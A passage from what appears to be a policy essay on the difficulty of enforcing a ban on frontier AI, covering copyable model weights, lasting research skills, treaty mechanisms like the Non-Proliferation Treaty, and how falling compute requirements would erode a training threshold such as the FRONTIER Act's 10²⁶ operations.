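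Weights are even harder to get rid of. The 70 billion parameters of Apertus, the Swiss public model, take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a memory card. A government could order a company to delete its models but could never be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Such an order would be pointless for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone has been able to download its weights since November 4. Even if every American company deleted all its models, a developer could start again from those weights.

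AI skills would fade more slowly than skills did in nuclear power, where engineers retired during decades without new reactor orders. AI researchers could keep working on smaller models, and much of what they know is in published papers.

A treaty might help a ban last longer. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets inspectors check that countries keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons, and a country that leaves has to give three months' notice, so a government that changes its mind faces an international dispute. No treaty yet obliges any country to stop developing frontier models.

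Finally, an AI ban could weaken without anyone repealing it. Suppose Congress banned training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. If the compute needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, then after four years a developer could match a model trained at that limit with 1/64 of the compute, or about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a quarter of what the Swiss used to train Apertus. A halt would slow the research behind this trend, but universities and foreign developers would continue that research. Congress would have to keep passing new laws to lower the limit.
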